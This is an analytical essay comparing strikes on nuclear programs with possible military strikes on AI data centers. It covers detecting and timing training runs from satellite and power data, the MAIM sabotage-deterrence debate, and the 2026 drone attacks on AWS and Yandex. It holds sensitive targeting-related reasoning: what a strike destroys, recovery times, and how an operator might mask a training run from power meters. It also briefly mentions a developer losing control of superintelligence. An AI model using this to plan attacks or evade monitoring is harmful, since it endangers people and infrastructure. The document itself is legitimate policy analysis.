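Trump claimed after the American attack that it had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment program. Within days, the press reported an early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm, that the strikes had set the program back only "a few months", according to MPR News' *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back* (2025). Other American officials later estimated the setback at about two years.

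| When | Source | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Before June 2025 | US intelligence | Three to six months needed to build a bomb |
| Late June 2025 | Defense Intelligence Agency | Setback of a few months |
| After the June strikes | Other US officials | Setback of about two years |
| Summer 2025 | US intelligence | Nine months to a year needed to build a bomb |
| May 2026 | US intelligence | Unchanged from summer 2025 |

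The estimates may conflict less than they appear to, because a country that needs years to rebuild its nuclear industry may still be able to make a single bomb sooner. Iran might need two years to replace what it lost at Natanz and Fordow, but much less time to enrich part of its existing uranium stock at a small hidden plant.

The revised intelligence estimate implies a delay of three to nine months. The delay was three months if Iran had needed six months before the attack and nine after it, and nine months if it had needed three before and twelve after. This range is closer to the early figure of a few months than to two years, and it fits the "modest" effect that Kreps and Fuhrmann found in earlier cases.

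The estimate measures how long Iran would need to build a bomb once it decided to, so it does not shrink just because time passes. In May 2026, almost a year after the June strikes, analysts were still estimating about a year. If the strikes did not change whether Iran would decide to build a bomb, they changed only how long the work would then take.

Two months of renewed war did not change the estimate, which experts cited by Israel National News attribute to the enriched uranium that Iran still held. The main enrichment sites were already badly damaged, so hitting them again would have achieved little. Some American officials considered sending ground forces to seize or destroy the uranium. In August 2026 experts were still warning that Iran might have enough uranium for up to ten bombs after further processing, according to Ynetnews' *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's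 nuclear program remains a threat* (2026).

### What inspectors can and cannot account for

Before June 2025 the IAEA inspected Iranian facilities almost daily. It withdrew all its inspectors for safety at the end of June, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on inspection procedures. Inspectors returned to several undamaged sites, including Bushehr and the Tehran research reactor (Castanet, *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*), but Iran did not let them into the bombed sites.

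European governments brought back the UN's old sanctions on Iran in the same month as the Cairo agreement, and Iran declared the agreement over on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution criticizing Iran. After the attacks of 2026, Iran also kept inspectors out of the Tehran reactor. The agency reported on 13 November 2026 that Bushehr was the only declared facility for which Iran had given it information or access.

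Inspectors could not verify Iran's 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium or another 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Infobae's *La agencia atómica de la ONU instó a Irán* (2026) reports that they did not know how many centrifuges Iran had or whether it had stopped enriching uranium. They also did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was.

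The IAEA believes that about half of the highly enriched uranium was in the Isfahan tunnels. Grossi said in June 2026 that the "widespread impression" was that the stock had not moved, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The size of the stock, 440.9 kg, is an estimate for June 2025. The IAEA has not accused Iran of diverting the uranium to weapons, but it has said that it can no longer rule this out.

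On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026).

### The case that the strikes succeeded

Defenders of the strikes can point to the heavy damage that the June 2025 attacks did to Iran's working enrichment plants. The United States estimates that Iran would now need longer to build a bomb, and no public evidence shows that it has built one. The White House also argues that the 2026 war destroyed much of the defense industry that had protected the nuclear program. Secretary of State Marco Rubio makes a related argument about air defenses. If Iran can no longer defend its sites, Israel or the United States can attack again when they detect rebuilding, so the delay from one strike matters less.

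That argument depends on detecting the rebuilding. In November 2026 the US State Department was offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which suggests that US officials thought they did not know enough.

Iran's lack of a bomb is weaker evidence that the strikes worked than it seems. American intelligence agencies believed in 2025 that Iran had not decided to build one, so if they were right, it might have had no bomb in 2026 even without the attacks. Defenders who accept Netanyahu's claim that Iran had begun turning uranium into weapons can credit the strikes with much more.

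Matthew Kroenig, an American strategist, argued in The Washington Post that other governments would now expect a "devastating confrontation with the Pentagon" if they started a weapons program. *Trump's bombs won't solve the nuclear proliferation problem*, an opinion article in The Hill, quotes him and disagrees. Most countries that might seek nuclear weapons are American allies and partners, according to CNAS's *What's Making Some Countries Daydream About Nukes Again?* (2025), and they have much less reason to fear American bombers. Hostile governments might also decide to hide their work better or finish it faster.

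### The case that they traded inspection for uncertainty

Critics point out that inspectors knew roughly how much highly enriched uranium Iran had before the strikes and have not been able to check since. The attackers gave up the best means of noticing if Iran started to build a bomb in exchange for a delay of some months. In a speech reported in Mehr News' *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*, Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, blamed the attacks for the agency's loss of knowledge and complained that its board never condemned them, although it had condemned Israel's raid on Osirak.

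The United States, Britain, France and Germany say no technical obstacle now keeps inspectors away from the damaged sites. They told the IAEA board in November 2026 that Iran should let inspectors return, according to *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting* by the Iranian outlet ABNA24. Grossi also says a state may never suspend its safeguards agreement. Bombing interrupted the inspections, but Iran has chosen to keep most of its sites closed.

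Still, the attacks gave Iran a new reason to refuse inspections. If inspectors confirmed where the uranium was and their findings reached Washington or Israel, those findings could be used to choose targets. Iran accuses the IAEA of passing on such information, and the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, has promised to protect confidential information. His promise can't remove the risk as long as Trump threatens more strikes.

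Inspectors had not seen everything before June 2025, which weakens the critics' case. Iran had left their questions about undeclared material unanswered for years and had only just told them about the new plant. But inspectors were measuring the declared stock of 60 percent uranium, the material that could most quickly become a bomb. On the present evidence, the strikes seriously damaged Iran's ability to make more of it but also caused inspectors to lose track of the stock Iran already had.

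More bombing seems unlikely to reverse that loss. In July 2026 American analysts judged that continuing strikes would probably not soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026). On 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, had signed a memorandum saying that a final agreement would settle what happened to the enriched uranium, including by diluting it in Iran under IAEA supervision. Trump declared the memorandum dead three weeks later, and in November he suggested he did not need a deal.

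## Could an AI project be identified and timed as a reactor was?

Outsiders can find the largest AI data centers in satellite images and estimate how much computing power they hold. They can't easily tell whether the chips inside are training a new model or serving customers, or reliably calculate how capable a new model will be. Timing is also a problem. Begin and Olmert both wanted to strike before a reactor started, because they expected a later attack to spread radioactive material. Several events in AI development might give an attacker a similar deadline, but the ones that might make a later attack harder happen inside a company's computers, where outsiders can't see them.

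### Finding the buildings

*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, estimates the electrical power available to the computers at each large site. In November 2026 the largest was New Carlisle, which Amazon owns and the AI company Anthropic uses, at about 1,037 megawatts (MW). Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, had about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, had 824 MW. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

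Epoch's researchers find candidate sites in company announcements, news reports and social media, then study permits and satellite images. If they know the type and number of chips, they estimate the site's power by multiplying that number by the power each chip's server draws. Otherwise they often estimate it from the cooling equipment, which is visible from above. Nearly all the electricity chips use turns into heat, so the amount of cooling indicates how much power the site uses. About 80 percent of the time, an estimate falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site that Epoch puts at 1,000 MW therefore probably has between about 700 and 1,400 MW.

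Large American data centers are publicly known, as Osirak was, because their owners announce them. China's are harder to track. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, its database covers 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. Only three are Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources rather than to where companies are building. Governments have spies and better satellites than Epoch, but the public record is thinnest for China, the country that Jacob Stokes, in his CNAS report, suggested the United States might have to stop.

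Outsiders can still learn a good deal about a Chinese site once they have found it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data center in Inner Mongolia with 170 MW of power and names the two types of Huawei chip it probably uses. Epoch expects the site to reach 351 MW in early 2028 and mentions an unconfirmed report that the campus could grow to 50 buildings.

Smaller sites would be much harder to identify. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide. This is probably an undercount because it misses some Chinese and company-owned facilities. An electricity company would notice a steady load of 10 MW, but could not tell from the load alone that the site was used for AI. A 0.1 MW data center could be mistaken for a hospital, a hotel or a cold-storage warehouse.

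The al-Kibar reactor looked like an ordinary large store from above, and a data center could be disguised in the same way. Its power use might reveal it, as *How to Catch a GPU* points out, but measuring that use normally requires help from the local electricity company, which a rival state would not allow. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists other ways to find hidden sites, including infrared images, suppliers' records and inspections modeled on the IAEA's that would check building designs for hidden rooms. Inspections need the host government's consent, so they are more useful for enforcing a treaty than for planning an attack.

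Outsiders can disagree about what even a well-known site contains. In April 2026 civil rights and environmental groups sued over what they believed were 33 gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power Musk's data centers. The state regulator then confirmed 46, and Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counted 59 in satellite images taken in mid-May. Some of the turbines may have arrived between the counts. Even so, a government still relying on the first figure by mid-May would have underestimated the number of turbines by almost half.

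### From electricity to capability

Physicists could estimate how much plutonium a reactor would make from its power and running time. A similar product gives the amount of computation in a training run:

operations = number of chips × operations per chip per second × share of capacity used × seconds

Take a site with the computing power of a million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. Each can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the developer uses 40 percent of that capacity for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the run takes:

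10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁷ operations

An outsider who knew only a site's power could badly misjudge its computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has 18 percent of the power of Colossus 2 but only 7 percent of its computing capacity, because Horinger's Huawei chips do less computing per megawatt. Someone who assumed that the two sites used equally efficient chips would overestimate Horinger's capacity by a factor of about 2.5.

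Estimating capability from computation is even less certain. A reactor fuelled with natural uranium produces about 1 gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, a rate set by physics. AI developers, however, keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. Epoch AI estimates that these improvements make a given amount of computation three times as effective each year, with a plausible range of two to six times. Over two years, that range widens to between 4 and 36 times. Even an outsider who knew exactly how much computation a training run used would need to know how efficient the developer's methods were to estimate the resulting model's capability.

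There is also no AI equivalent of the 8 kg of plutonium that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. Nobody knows how many operations would produce AGI or superintelligence, or whether more computation with present methods would do it at all. Delaney points out that spies might report accurately on a rival's work and their government could still misjudge the consequences, because forecasting the effects of an unprecedented technology is much harder than following its development.

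### Training, serving customers and experiments

Epoch AI's definition of an AI data center covers sites where companies experiment on models, train them or run them for customers. A company can do all three in one building. According to Epoch AI, media reports suggest that OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for experiments rather than final training runs.

The company using a site can also change without any visible construction. Cleanview, citing a stock-market filing, reports that Musk's company agreed in May 2026 to sell computing capacity at the Colossus sites to its competitor Anthropic. Epoch AI now lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the software company Cursor as users of Colossus 2. An attacker who wanted to stop one developer's project there might hit another developer's project, or a service with millions of ordinary users.

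Osirak could also have served two purposes, research and plutonium production, but switching to plutonium would have required physical work that an inspector might have noticed. Engineers can switch a data center from serving customers to training by loading different software, if a fast enough network links the chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains how electricity use might reveal a switch between training a model and serving customers. During training, thousands of chips process separate batches of data and then exchange results before the next step, so their power use rises and falls together. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model, power use across the data center rose or fell by tens of megawatts in an instant. Chips serving customers don't need to wait for one another. They use more power while processing a request than while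 generating the answer, but different requests reach these stages at different times.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026) tests whether a power meter outside the chips could detect the regular rhythm of training. Its detector tracks this rhythm as its speed drifts and smaller jobs run in the background. The method has been tested only on simulated power readings because no real ones were available. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an operator might also disguise a training run with a small loss of performance, for example by adding servers slowly.

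A successful detector would show that someone was training a large model, but not which model it was or whether the developer expected it to be much better than the last one.

### What could take the place of the photographs?

The photographs from inside al-Kibar were persuasive because a reactor's design reveals its function. Photographs from inside a data center would show racks of chips, cables and cooling pipes. A specialist might be able to count and identify the chips and judge whether the network could support a large training run. That would improve the estimate of the site's capacity, but it would not show how the site was being used, because a company can use the same racks to answer customers' questions.

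Documents and files stolen from the developer would be more informative. A training plan or a log of the run would show that a project of a certain size was under way, but not what the model could do, since developers themselves usually have to test a model to learn that. Internal test results would be evidence of capability, but only for the version tested.

Stolen test results would also be harder to check than the al-Kibar photographs, which the CIA could compare with satellite images of the building. Someone could forge a table of test scores in minutes, and satellite images couldn't show whether the scores were real.

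The best evidence of a model's capability would be its weights, because a government that stole them could run and test the model. But that government would then have the model too, which would give it less reason to attack. Delaney argues that if China could keep stealing American weights late in a race, the United States might never gain a large lead. He adds that China might have too few chips to use a stolen model as fully as its owner could. A government in that position might still fear falling behind, but as much because of its shortage of chips as because of the rival's new model.

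None of this material would establish what the rival government meant to do with the model. Analysts inferred al-Kibar's purpose by ruling out other uses, but that reasoning doesn't work for a general AI model, which has many profitable civilian uses. By the standards Michael Hayden used when he briefed Bush in 2007, an analyst with a stolen training log might have high confidence that a company was training a very large model but low confidence that the project was part of a bid for dominance.

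Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no state could trust a rival that alone possessed superintelligence, whatever the rival promised, and that the developer might lose control of the system anyway. If they are right, purpose matters less for an AI project than for a reactor, and an attacker would not need to prove hostile intent. It would need much better evidence of capability, because a model that fell well short of superintelligence would not pose the danger they describe.

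### Possible deadlines

Outsiders could follow the work leading up to Israel's deadline for striking Osirak, and Israel expected an attack after that deadline to do unacceptable harm. No single event in AI development clearly has both features.

| Event | Could outsiders see it? | Would it close a window for attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips installed | Partly, from construction and cooling equipment | No |
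| Training run begun | Perhaps, with a meter near the site | No |
| Run finished and weights copied | Almost certainly not | Yes, for that model |
| AI research automated | Probably only with access to the developer's records | Possibly, but gradually |

The installation of chips is the easiest of these to follow. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI. But they have no single start date, because companies bring buildings into use one after another. Epoch lists New Carlisle as having no working capacity in May 2025, the equivalent of 300,000 H100s in late June, 470,000 that December and 690,000 the following March. Running chips also don't become radioactive, so an attacker would not need to strike before the site opens to avoid releasing radiation. It might prefer to wait, since an unfinished building contains few chips.

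The start of a training run might cause a sudden jump in power use, but similar jumps can occur later, for example when the system saves an intermediate version of the model. The developer can also stop a run, resume it, and follow it with further stages of training. The period in which an attack could interrupt the work begins when the run starts.

The copying of finished weights is the closest match to fuel loading at Osirak, because it too would set a deadline for an attack, though for a different reason. Begin wanted to strike before the reactor was fueled because he was concerned about fallout, although bombs could still have destroyed it afterward. Once a developer has copies of the weights elsewhere, destroying the data center would not destroy the model. Iran's stock of enriched uranium posed a similar problem in 2025.

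Satellites can't detect a file being copied. Power use might fall when a training run ends, but the operator can start another job at once. A public release would reveal that the model exists, possibly months after the developer began using it internally. Each new model needs another run, so the deadline would recur. A government that missed one deadline could try to stop the next run, unless the finished model was already powerful enough to prevent an attack. The attacker would therefore have to judge in advance which model would be decisive.

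Hendrycks and Khoja propose that rivals should intervene when AI research becomes automated. They call this an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human involvement, and distinguish it from the present use of AI to help human researchers. They fear that such a project could advance so quickly that other countries would never catch up. If so, rivals might permanently lose the chance to intervene.

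The point at which an AI project crossed the line would be very hard to date. Delaney calls the line "fuzzy and continuous" and describes how a country could exploit this by enlarging its data centers and training runs a little at a time, never taking a step big enough to provoke an attack. Researchers might also hand over most of their tasks to AI systems and keep a few decisions for themselves, so even an insider could be unsure whether the project had crossed the line.

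An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point compares detecting superintelligence with detecting the first Soviet nuclear test. American and British aircraft detected the test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, but some senior officials in Washington refused to believe it until they saw more evidence. According to the article, there will probably be no equivalent of those filters for superintelligence, and people may recognize such a system only gradually, after it exists.

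### Comparing the clocks

Israel took about seven months from approving the Osirak strike in October 1980 to carrying it out, and about six from seeing the al-Kibar photographs to bombing the reactor. AI developers could complete a large training run in about the same time.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Approval to strike, Osirak | About 7 months |
| Photographs to strike, al-Kibar | About 6 months |
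| Largest training runs in late 2026, on the recent trend | About 7 months |
| Longest training run worth doing | About 9 months |
| Doubling of the record computing power at one site | 7 months |
| Doubling of the length of software task AI can complete | 129 days |

Epoch AI finds that training runs for the largest language models have grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. It also calculates a limit beyond which a longer run makes no economic sense. Suppose a developer needs a model by a fixed date. An early start allows more time for training, but it commits the developer to older methods and chips. If methods improve threefold a year and chips improve 1.35 times for the same price, the best length for the run is:

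1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 0.71 years, or about 8.6 months

Epoch expects the longest runs to reach this limit around May 2027. Half a year earlier, at the same rate of growth, they would last seven months, which is the figure in the table. The estimate is rough, because Epoch's range for reaching the limit extends from August 2025 to September 2029. Runs would already last almost nine months if the earliest date is right, but only a little over three if the latest is.

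Suppose a government obtained proof on the first day of a seven-month training run. At the pace of the Osirak strike in 1980–81, it would attack as the run ended, and at the pace of the al-Kibar strike in 2007, about a month before. If the proof arrived halfway through, only three and a half months would remain. In 2007, the American checks on the photographs alone took from April to June.

Neither Israeli government moved as fast as it could have. Begin postponed the raid several times, and Olmert first tried to persuade Bush to attack. A government that had rehearsed its choices, as Stokes recommends, could act sooner. But some of the delay in 2007 came from checking whether the evidence was genuine, and a government that skipped this step would be more likely to attack by mistake.

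Intelligence about AI also goes out of date faster. Osirak's design power was 40 MW in both October 1980 and June 1981, so an estimate of its output remained useful throughout. But the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

The models themselves change as quickly, so a briefing on a rival's best model could describe a system that the rival had already replaced. METR, a research organization, measures the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete half the time, based on how many hours a skilled human would need. In a Globaia chart using METR's data to April 2026, that length doubles every 129 days, which is about a threefold increase over seven months. The best score on a broader index of AI tests has been rising by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it would rise about 8 points in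 seven months, roughly the gap between OpenAI's o1-mini of September 2024 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro of March 2025.

A government could get more warning by watching construction instead of training. It might have more than a year to prepare, but it would have to decide before the site had trained anything, when the evidence about the developer's plans was weakest. Begin faced a similar choice, but he knew roughly how much plutonium Osirak could make.

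### RAND's objection and the replies

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), three researchers at RAND, doubted that governments could know enough to act on MAIM, the proposal to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Their paper, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, came out in March 2025, the same month as the proposal.

Mazarr, one of the three, later restated their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is "no obvious threshold" at which to attack. Each side would watch the other with growing suspicion and might mistake ordinary progress for the decisive step. The RAND researchers warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

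They also doubted that the threat was believable or would deter anyone. Mazarr writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, the RAND researchers point out that a state that gives in to the threat loses its AI program, which is about what it would lose in an attack. It might therefore prefer to continue and hope to finish first.

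Other critics have focused on MAIM's lack of a clear threshold. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where each side knows that a nuclear attack would bring retaliation. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treats a clearly communicated red line as one of the conditions for successful deterrence and finds that MAIM falls short.

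Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does have a red line, the fully automated development of AI by AI. They agree that "AGI" would be too vague, but deny that deterrence needs a precise limit. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival appears eager to test that threshold. Governments could clarify their limits through talks, or through minor sabotage that warned of worse to come.

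Their example shows that a threat can work when its limit is vague. It doesn't solve detection, because a government knows something has happened when its power grid fails. Delaney defends ambiguity with the similar example of Russian pilots who approach NATO territory without knowing exactly what would get them shot down. But NATO can follow their aircraft on radar. With automated research, governments may be unsure both where the limit lies and whether a rival has reached it.

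Hendrycks and Khoja have a stronger answer on access to information. They describe security at most AI companies as "remarkably lax" and expect that capable states can learn what the companies are doing. The al-Kibar case supports them to some extent, since the Mossad needed only one official's computer to turn a suspicion into near certainty. But companies can improve their security, and a government that threatens to attack based on stolen files gives them a strong reason to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid extreme hardening and accept inspections, but a state that feared an attack might choose extreme hardening and refuse inspections.

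They also argue that poor information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is fair, because frightened governments might consider sabotage even if nobody had proposed it as a policy. But a standing threat to attack makes misreading a rival more dangerous. The inspections and regular talks they propose would reduce that risk, and could work without the threat. They reply that states won't accept such measures unless forced to.

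Mazarr questions whether there will be a decisive moment. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields. If progress is that gradual, a government would have no deadline comparable to a reactor's startup, and much less reason to strike early. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Another RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), would make the American AI industry more resilient.

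If research does become fully automated, the time available for a response will depend on how fast the systems improve. David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, thinks the process could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years. If it took a year and a rival government detected it at once, that government could deliberate for as long as Olmert's did and still have about six months left. If it took three weeks, the government would have to decide beforehand what evidence would be enough to justify a strike.

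## What would bombing a data center destroy, and how soon could it be replaced?

Bombing a data center would destroy chips, buildings and electrical equipment. It would probably leave the developer with its model weights, its code and almost all of its researchers, so the length of the setback would depend mainly on how quickly the developer could get more chips. Attacks in 2026 provide some evidence. Seven months after Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, the company had still not restored its services in Bahrain and parts of the United Arab Emirates, though most of its customers were working again elsewhere. In October, Ukrainian drones hit the sites where the Russian company Yandex trains its AI models, and sanctions make it hard for Yandex to buy replacement chips.

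### The parts of an AI project

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) lists what a country needs to build advanced AI: specialized chips, electricity, water for cooling, data and skilled staff. Each takes a different length of time to add, and a shortage of one can leave the others idle. A developer with replacement chips, for example, could not use them without a building that had enough power and cooling. The paper gives no figures for these delays, so the times in the table are rough estimates.

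| Part of the project | What a strike would remove | Could the developer copy it beforehand? | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, power and cooling | Whatever was at the site | No, but it may have other sites | Months to repair, up to two years to build anew |
| Chips | Those destroyed or damaged | No | Months if suppliers will sell, years if they won't |
| Model weights and code | Copies kept at the site | Yes | Hours, from a copy |
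| Training data | Copies kept at the site | Yes | Hours or days, from a copy |
| Staff | People working there | No | Years |

The weights are the most valuable part and among the easiest to save. A model with a trillion numbers, at 2 bytes each, fills 2 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. To continue an unfinished run, a developer also needs the running averages that the training software uses to work out its next adjustment. These bring the total to roughly 14 terabytes. A link carrying 100 gigabits per second could send that to another city in about 19 minutes:

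14 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10¹¹ bits per second ≈ 1,100 seconds

Developers already save copies of a partly trained model, called checkpoints, because chips fail during long runs. A checkpoint protects a run against bombing only if the developer keeps it at another site, but every extra copy of the weights gives spies another chance to steal them.

A strike on a data center could kill the technicians who run the machines, but the researchers who design AI models usually work in offices elsewhere. An attacker would have to target them separately, as Israel did with Iran's nuclear scientists in June 2025. A country can also lose experts without being attacked. Russia's AI industry was already short of skilled engineers before the October strikes, according to Mint's *Decoded*.

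Older data centers can't always take over from a damaged one. Clancy and Naugle point out that the newest AI equipment uses more electricity and gives off more heat than ordinary servers, and needs liquid cooling, so an existing building may need major upgrades before it can house this equipment.

Iraq could not copy any part of Osirak before the strike. It still had its one load of fuel afterward, but France, its only supplier, declined to rebuild the reactor. An AI developer whose foreign supplier refused to replace its chips would be in a similar position, except that it would still have its model.

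### How long would a training run take after a strike?

Suppose a project loses a share s of its computing power. If the surviving chips can divide the work evenly, a run that would have taken T days now takes:

T ÷ (1 − s)

Losing 30 percent stretches a 100-day run to 100 ÷ 0.7, or about 143 days. That is the result if the strike comes before the run begins. If it comes on day t, and the latest copy stored elsewhere is c days old, the developer has to repeat c days of work and then finish the rest:

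total days = t + (T − t + c) ÷ (1 − s)

For a 100-day run and a 30 percent loss, the results are:

| When the strike comes | Copy stored elsewhere | Total length of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run begins | Not needed | 143 days |
| Day 60 | One day old | 119 days |
| Day 60 | None | 203 days |
| After day 100 | Finished weights | 100 days |

On day 60, a recent copy saves the developer 84 days.

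The formula leaves out the time needed to repair connections and restart the software. It also assumes that a fast enough network still links the surviving chips, which may be false if a strike cuts a campus in two. It stops being useful for very heavy losses, because the developer would do better to wait for new chips. After a 90 percent loss on day 60, for example, the remaining 41 days of work would take 410 days on the surviving chips.

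A company can also protect an important training run by taking chips from other work. Suppose it uses 40 percent of its chips for the run and 60 percent for customers and experiments, and a strike destroys 30 percent of the total. If the surviving chips are suitable, the company can give the run as many chips as before and finish it on time, while customers and experiments get half as many as they had. Running fewer experiments would set back the next model, because developers rely on them to find better methods.

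### The attacks on Amazon's data centers

On 1 March 2026, what Amazon called "objects" hit one of its data centers in the UAE, "creating sparks and fire", and about 60 services failed, 404 Media reported that day. Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), later said drones had directly struck two of its sites in the UAE and another drone had landed near a site in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut the power supply, and water used to fight the fires damaged more equipment, according to AWS's account quoted in Fortune (2026).

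AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, separate sites that back one another up. A customer with copies in two zones can keep working if one burns down. But the drones disabled two of the three UAE zones at once and impaired one in Bahrain, which defeated this kind of planning, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) reports that banks, payment systems and ride-hailing services across the Gulf had trouble for more than 24 hours.

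Repairs took much longer. In April a second Bahrain zone failed, which took the whole region offline. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* reports that AWS told customers to expect several months of work in the UAE and stopped billing them there. In July Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). The claim is unconfirmed, and such a strike would have made little difference to customers because the region was already out of service.

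On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three UAE zones. It said the damage in Bahrain had spread across several zones and exceeded what its backup design could withstand. Most customers in both regions had already moved, using backups where they had them, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). In late October AWS had still not restored service in Bahrain or parts of the UAE, and it planned its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026).

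### Why cloud outages are a poor guide to training delays

The same attack stopped payments for about a day and closed buildings for more than seven months. Customers recovered long before the sites did because they could rent servers in other countries. The delay to a training project would likewise depend on what chips the developer could use elsewhere, so neither figure shows how long it would have lasted.

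A strike would disrupt AI training less than cloud outages might suggest. A payment service stops working within seconds of losing its servers, but a developer can stop a training run for a week, resume from a checkpoint and lose little more than that week.

They can also make it look too mild. A bank's website needs a modest number of ordinary servers, which a cloud company can supply at short notice. The largest training runs need hundreds of thousands of specialized chips on one network, and few companies, if any, keep that many idle. A developer that lost its main training site might have nowhere to move the run, even with a perfect copy of the weights.

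Iranian state television said the strikes were meant to highlight the centers' role in "supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities", according to The Intercept. Iran was not trying to delay a training run either, and AWS has publicly discussed customers' services and data but not training. It is not known whether the sites did any military work, or whether losing them hindered any armed force.

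### The strikes on Yandex

The October strikes in Russia come closer to the case strategists have in mind, because they hit machines that a company used to train AI models. Russia had begun attacking Ukrainian data centers on 23 September, and Ukraine retaliated. Between 8 and 11 October, Ukrainian drones hit three Yandex data centers, two of which housed the company's three supercomputers. Yandex had practiced for losing one of its six data centers but not three in four days, according to The New Indian Express' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services*, an Associated Press story. On 14 October Ukraine also hit an AI center for Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, that was still under construction, as Osirak was when Israel bombed it.

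Two of the Yandex supercomputers had trained YandexGPT, Russia's leading language model. They use Nvidia A100 chips, which date from 2020, and sanctions keep Yandex from upgrading them. The more powerful one ranked 19th in the world in 2021 but would now rank 101st, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*.

Accounts of the damage conflict. Computing specialists told the news site T-invariant that fire and smoke had probably damaged all three machines, and that soot might have reached the electronics through cooling systems that draw in outside air. They expected cleaning to take months and replacing damaged chips to take years. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) republished their assessment on 15 October.

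Eleven days later Yandex announced that all three supercomputers were unharmed, that it had moved them to safer places, and that they would resume training language models (The Moscow Times, *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says*, 2026). Unlike the specialists, who were judging from a distance, Yandex could inspect the machines, but it also had customers to reassure, so its statement does not settle whether the machines were damaged. Even by Yandex's own account, the supercomputers were still offline more than two weeks after the first strike.

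If Yandex is right, the strikes interrupted its work for weeks or months but destroyed none of its training chips. The specialists' account would mean that Russia has lost machines it may be unable to replace for years. One of them said that money was not the only problem, because customers worldwide are waiting for chips and other components, according to UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*. Tom's Hardware suggested that Yandex might have to train future models on Chinese machines.

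Mikhail Klimarev, who heads a Russian internet freedom group, told the Associated Press that the attacks set Russia "far behind in the AI race". Russia was already far behind, and the Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) notes that its AI industry was struggling to get enough chips and electricity before October. This makes it hard to tell how much delay the strikes caused, just as the war with Iran makes it hard to tell how much the Osirak strike delayed Iraq's nuclear program.

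### How quickly could lost computing power be made up?

A developer can recover computing power by installing new chips, or get by with less of it by using better training methods. Suppose its computing power was doubling every seven months, as the record at a single site has done recently, and suppliers kept delivering on schedule after the strike. It would regain its previous level after this many months:

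7 × log₂(1 + s)

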